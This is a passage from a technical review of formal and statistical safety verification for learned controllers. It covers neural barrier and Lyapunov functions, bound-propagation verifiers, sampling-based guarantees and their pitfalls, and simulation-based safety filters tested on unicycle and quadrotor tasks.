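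Other verifiers compute bounds on the network's output over a whole region and split the region where the bounds are too loose. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that this is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a widely used older solver, but it could verify forward invariance only for systems with up to six state variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses such bounds for barrier functions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds disturbances and runs its verifier on graphics processors for six systems, but reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The figure of six variables recurs in this work, though larger systems may have been verified.

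### Verifying a function of state and action

Formal verification of learned state-action functions appears to be rarer. Li and colleagues verified a function whose zero sublevel set must be state-action control-invariant, bounding the inner minimum from above and below.

Training uses a lower bound, computed by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. If the lower bound is above zero, no next action can help, so the pair is a genuine counterexample. The final proof uses an upper bound, the value of the action that a policy network chooses. If this is at most zero after every pair in the set, the function is valid. When the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the pair remains undecided, and a better policy network might settle it.

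They also changed the form of G. Over a short time step, an action's effect on safety is roughly the action multiplied by a slope that depends on the state, and ordinary networks represent such products poorly. Their network therefore multiplies the outputs of two branches, one that takes only the state and one that takes both the state and the action. As a result, the solver has to handle quadratic constraints as well as binary variables.

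Li and colleagues verified functions for four systems with three to six inputs, counting states and actions together. The verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69, apparently as a fraction of all state-action pairs. An ordinary network with more than twice as many parameters ended with an empty verified set on every task. For a point that accelerates along a line, the verified set was noticeably smaller than the known true set. They don't report how long the verification took.

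That proof covers only level zero. Someone using a Lyapunov density model may want to choose the level later, which requires a proof that G(s', μ(s')) ≤ G(s, a) at every level of interest. The designer would also have to show that G is never below the negative log density, which comes from another neural network.

### What random samples can establish

For larger systems, a designer can test pairs chosen at random. If a fraction p of all pairs violates the condition, the chance that N independent samples miss every violation is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If none of the N samples violates the condition, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because e⁻³ is about 5%. With 10,000 samples, this bound is about 0.03%, however many variables the system has.

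As with Hoeffding's inequality, the designer can't use the training samples and has to draw new ones. The program also has to search for a suitable next action for each sampled pair. The pair passes if the program finds one. Otherwise, the program should count a violation, even though a longer search might have succeeded.

The risk over a long run can be large even if only a small fraction of states violate the condition. Suppose a learned barrier function in the running example marks the interval |s| ≤ 1.0002 as safe, which is slightly too large. Every state with |s| ≤ 1.0001 has an action that keeps the next state in the interval, so only about 0.01% of the states violate the condition. A test with 10,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing all the violations.

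Suppose a safety filter uses this function while another controller always proposes the action 0. As in the earlier example with this controller, the filter lets the state move from 0.3 to the edge of the interval, which is now 1.0002. No action passes the filter's check there. Even if the controller applies −1 from then on, the state breaks the constraint |s| ≤ 3 on the 16th step. Random sampling rarely finds the violating states, but the system reaches them when it runs with this filter.

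One-step results carry over to whole runs if the samples follow the distribution of states and actions that the controller visits at each step. If the chance of a violation at each step is at most p, the chance of one within T steps is at most pT. To keep this bound to 1% over a million steps, p has to be at most one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million samples without a violation. Testing complete runs of the final controller avoids multiplying by T, but gives no information about what happens after the runs end.

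*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) takes a similar empirical approach. It trains an ordinary value function on a reward of 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, derives a threshold value above which states are predicted to be safe, and proposes metrics for how well the function works as a barrier. These metrics can help a designer choose between functions, but they can't rule out a gap as narrow as the one in the example.

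### Certifying a small set and simulating the rest

A designer can also avoid checking a large set in advance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, only a small base set around an equilibrium needs a certificate, and a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function provides it. Outside the base set, a learned backup policy, which doesn't have to be verified, tries to bring the system back. While the system runs, the controller simulates the backup policy from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulation reaches the base set in time without breaking the constraint.

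In the running example, if the base set is |s| ≤ 0.5 and the backup policy pushes towards zero with full force, the states that pass form the growing intervals described earlier. A horizon of three steps covers every state with |s| ≤ 0.9375. A poor backup policy would shrink this set but could not make it unsafe.

Besides accepting or rejecting states, the filter calculates how the simulated path would change with the current action. This gives linear limits on that action, and the filter picks the nearest action within them. The task policy trains with this filter in place.

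The method was safe in all 10,000 test episodes on each of two main tasks:

| | Unicycle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 10 |
| Task | Follow a path that leaves the lane | Fly a vertical loop that rises above a ceiling |
| Typical position error | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |
| Error with a hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 1.34 m |
| Training time for the task policy | 4.4 h | 12.8 h |
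| Computing time per decision | 0.3 ms | 0.6 ms |

For the unicycle, the errors are sideways distances from the path. Some error is unavoidable in both tasks because the path breaks the constraint. The learned backup policy helps because it can recover from more states. In a separate unicycle test with a longer horizon, the policy's set covered 98% of the largest control-invariant set on one cross-section. When the researchers removed the filter from the trained quadrotor controller, no episode was safe.

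The quadrotor has ten state variables, more than the systems in the neural-network verifications above, but it has no verified function over all ten. It has only a verified base set and a simulation for each state it visits. The work per simulated step grows with the cube of the number of state variables instead of exponentially.

The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics in which the action enters linearly, or at least a simulator that can supply derivatives. The system must also start in a state from which the backup policy succeeds. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path only at discrete times, so the guarantee between those times depends on a fast enough control rate. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* leaves uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work.

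The greedy policy of a learned state-action function could serve as the backup policy in such a scheme. An error in G would then shrink the safe set without admitting unsafe states. But the controller would need an accurate model at every step, which a state-action function was meant to make unnecessary.
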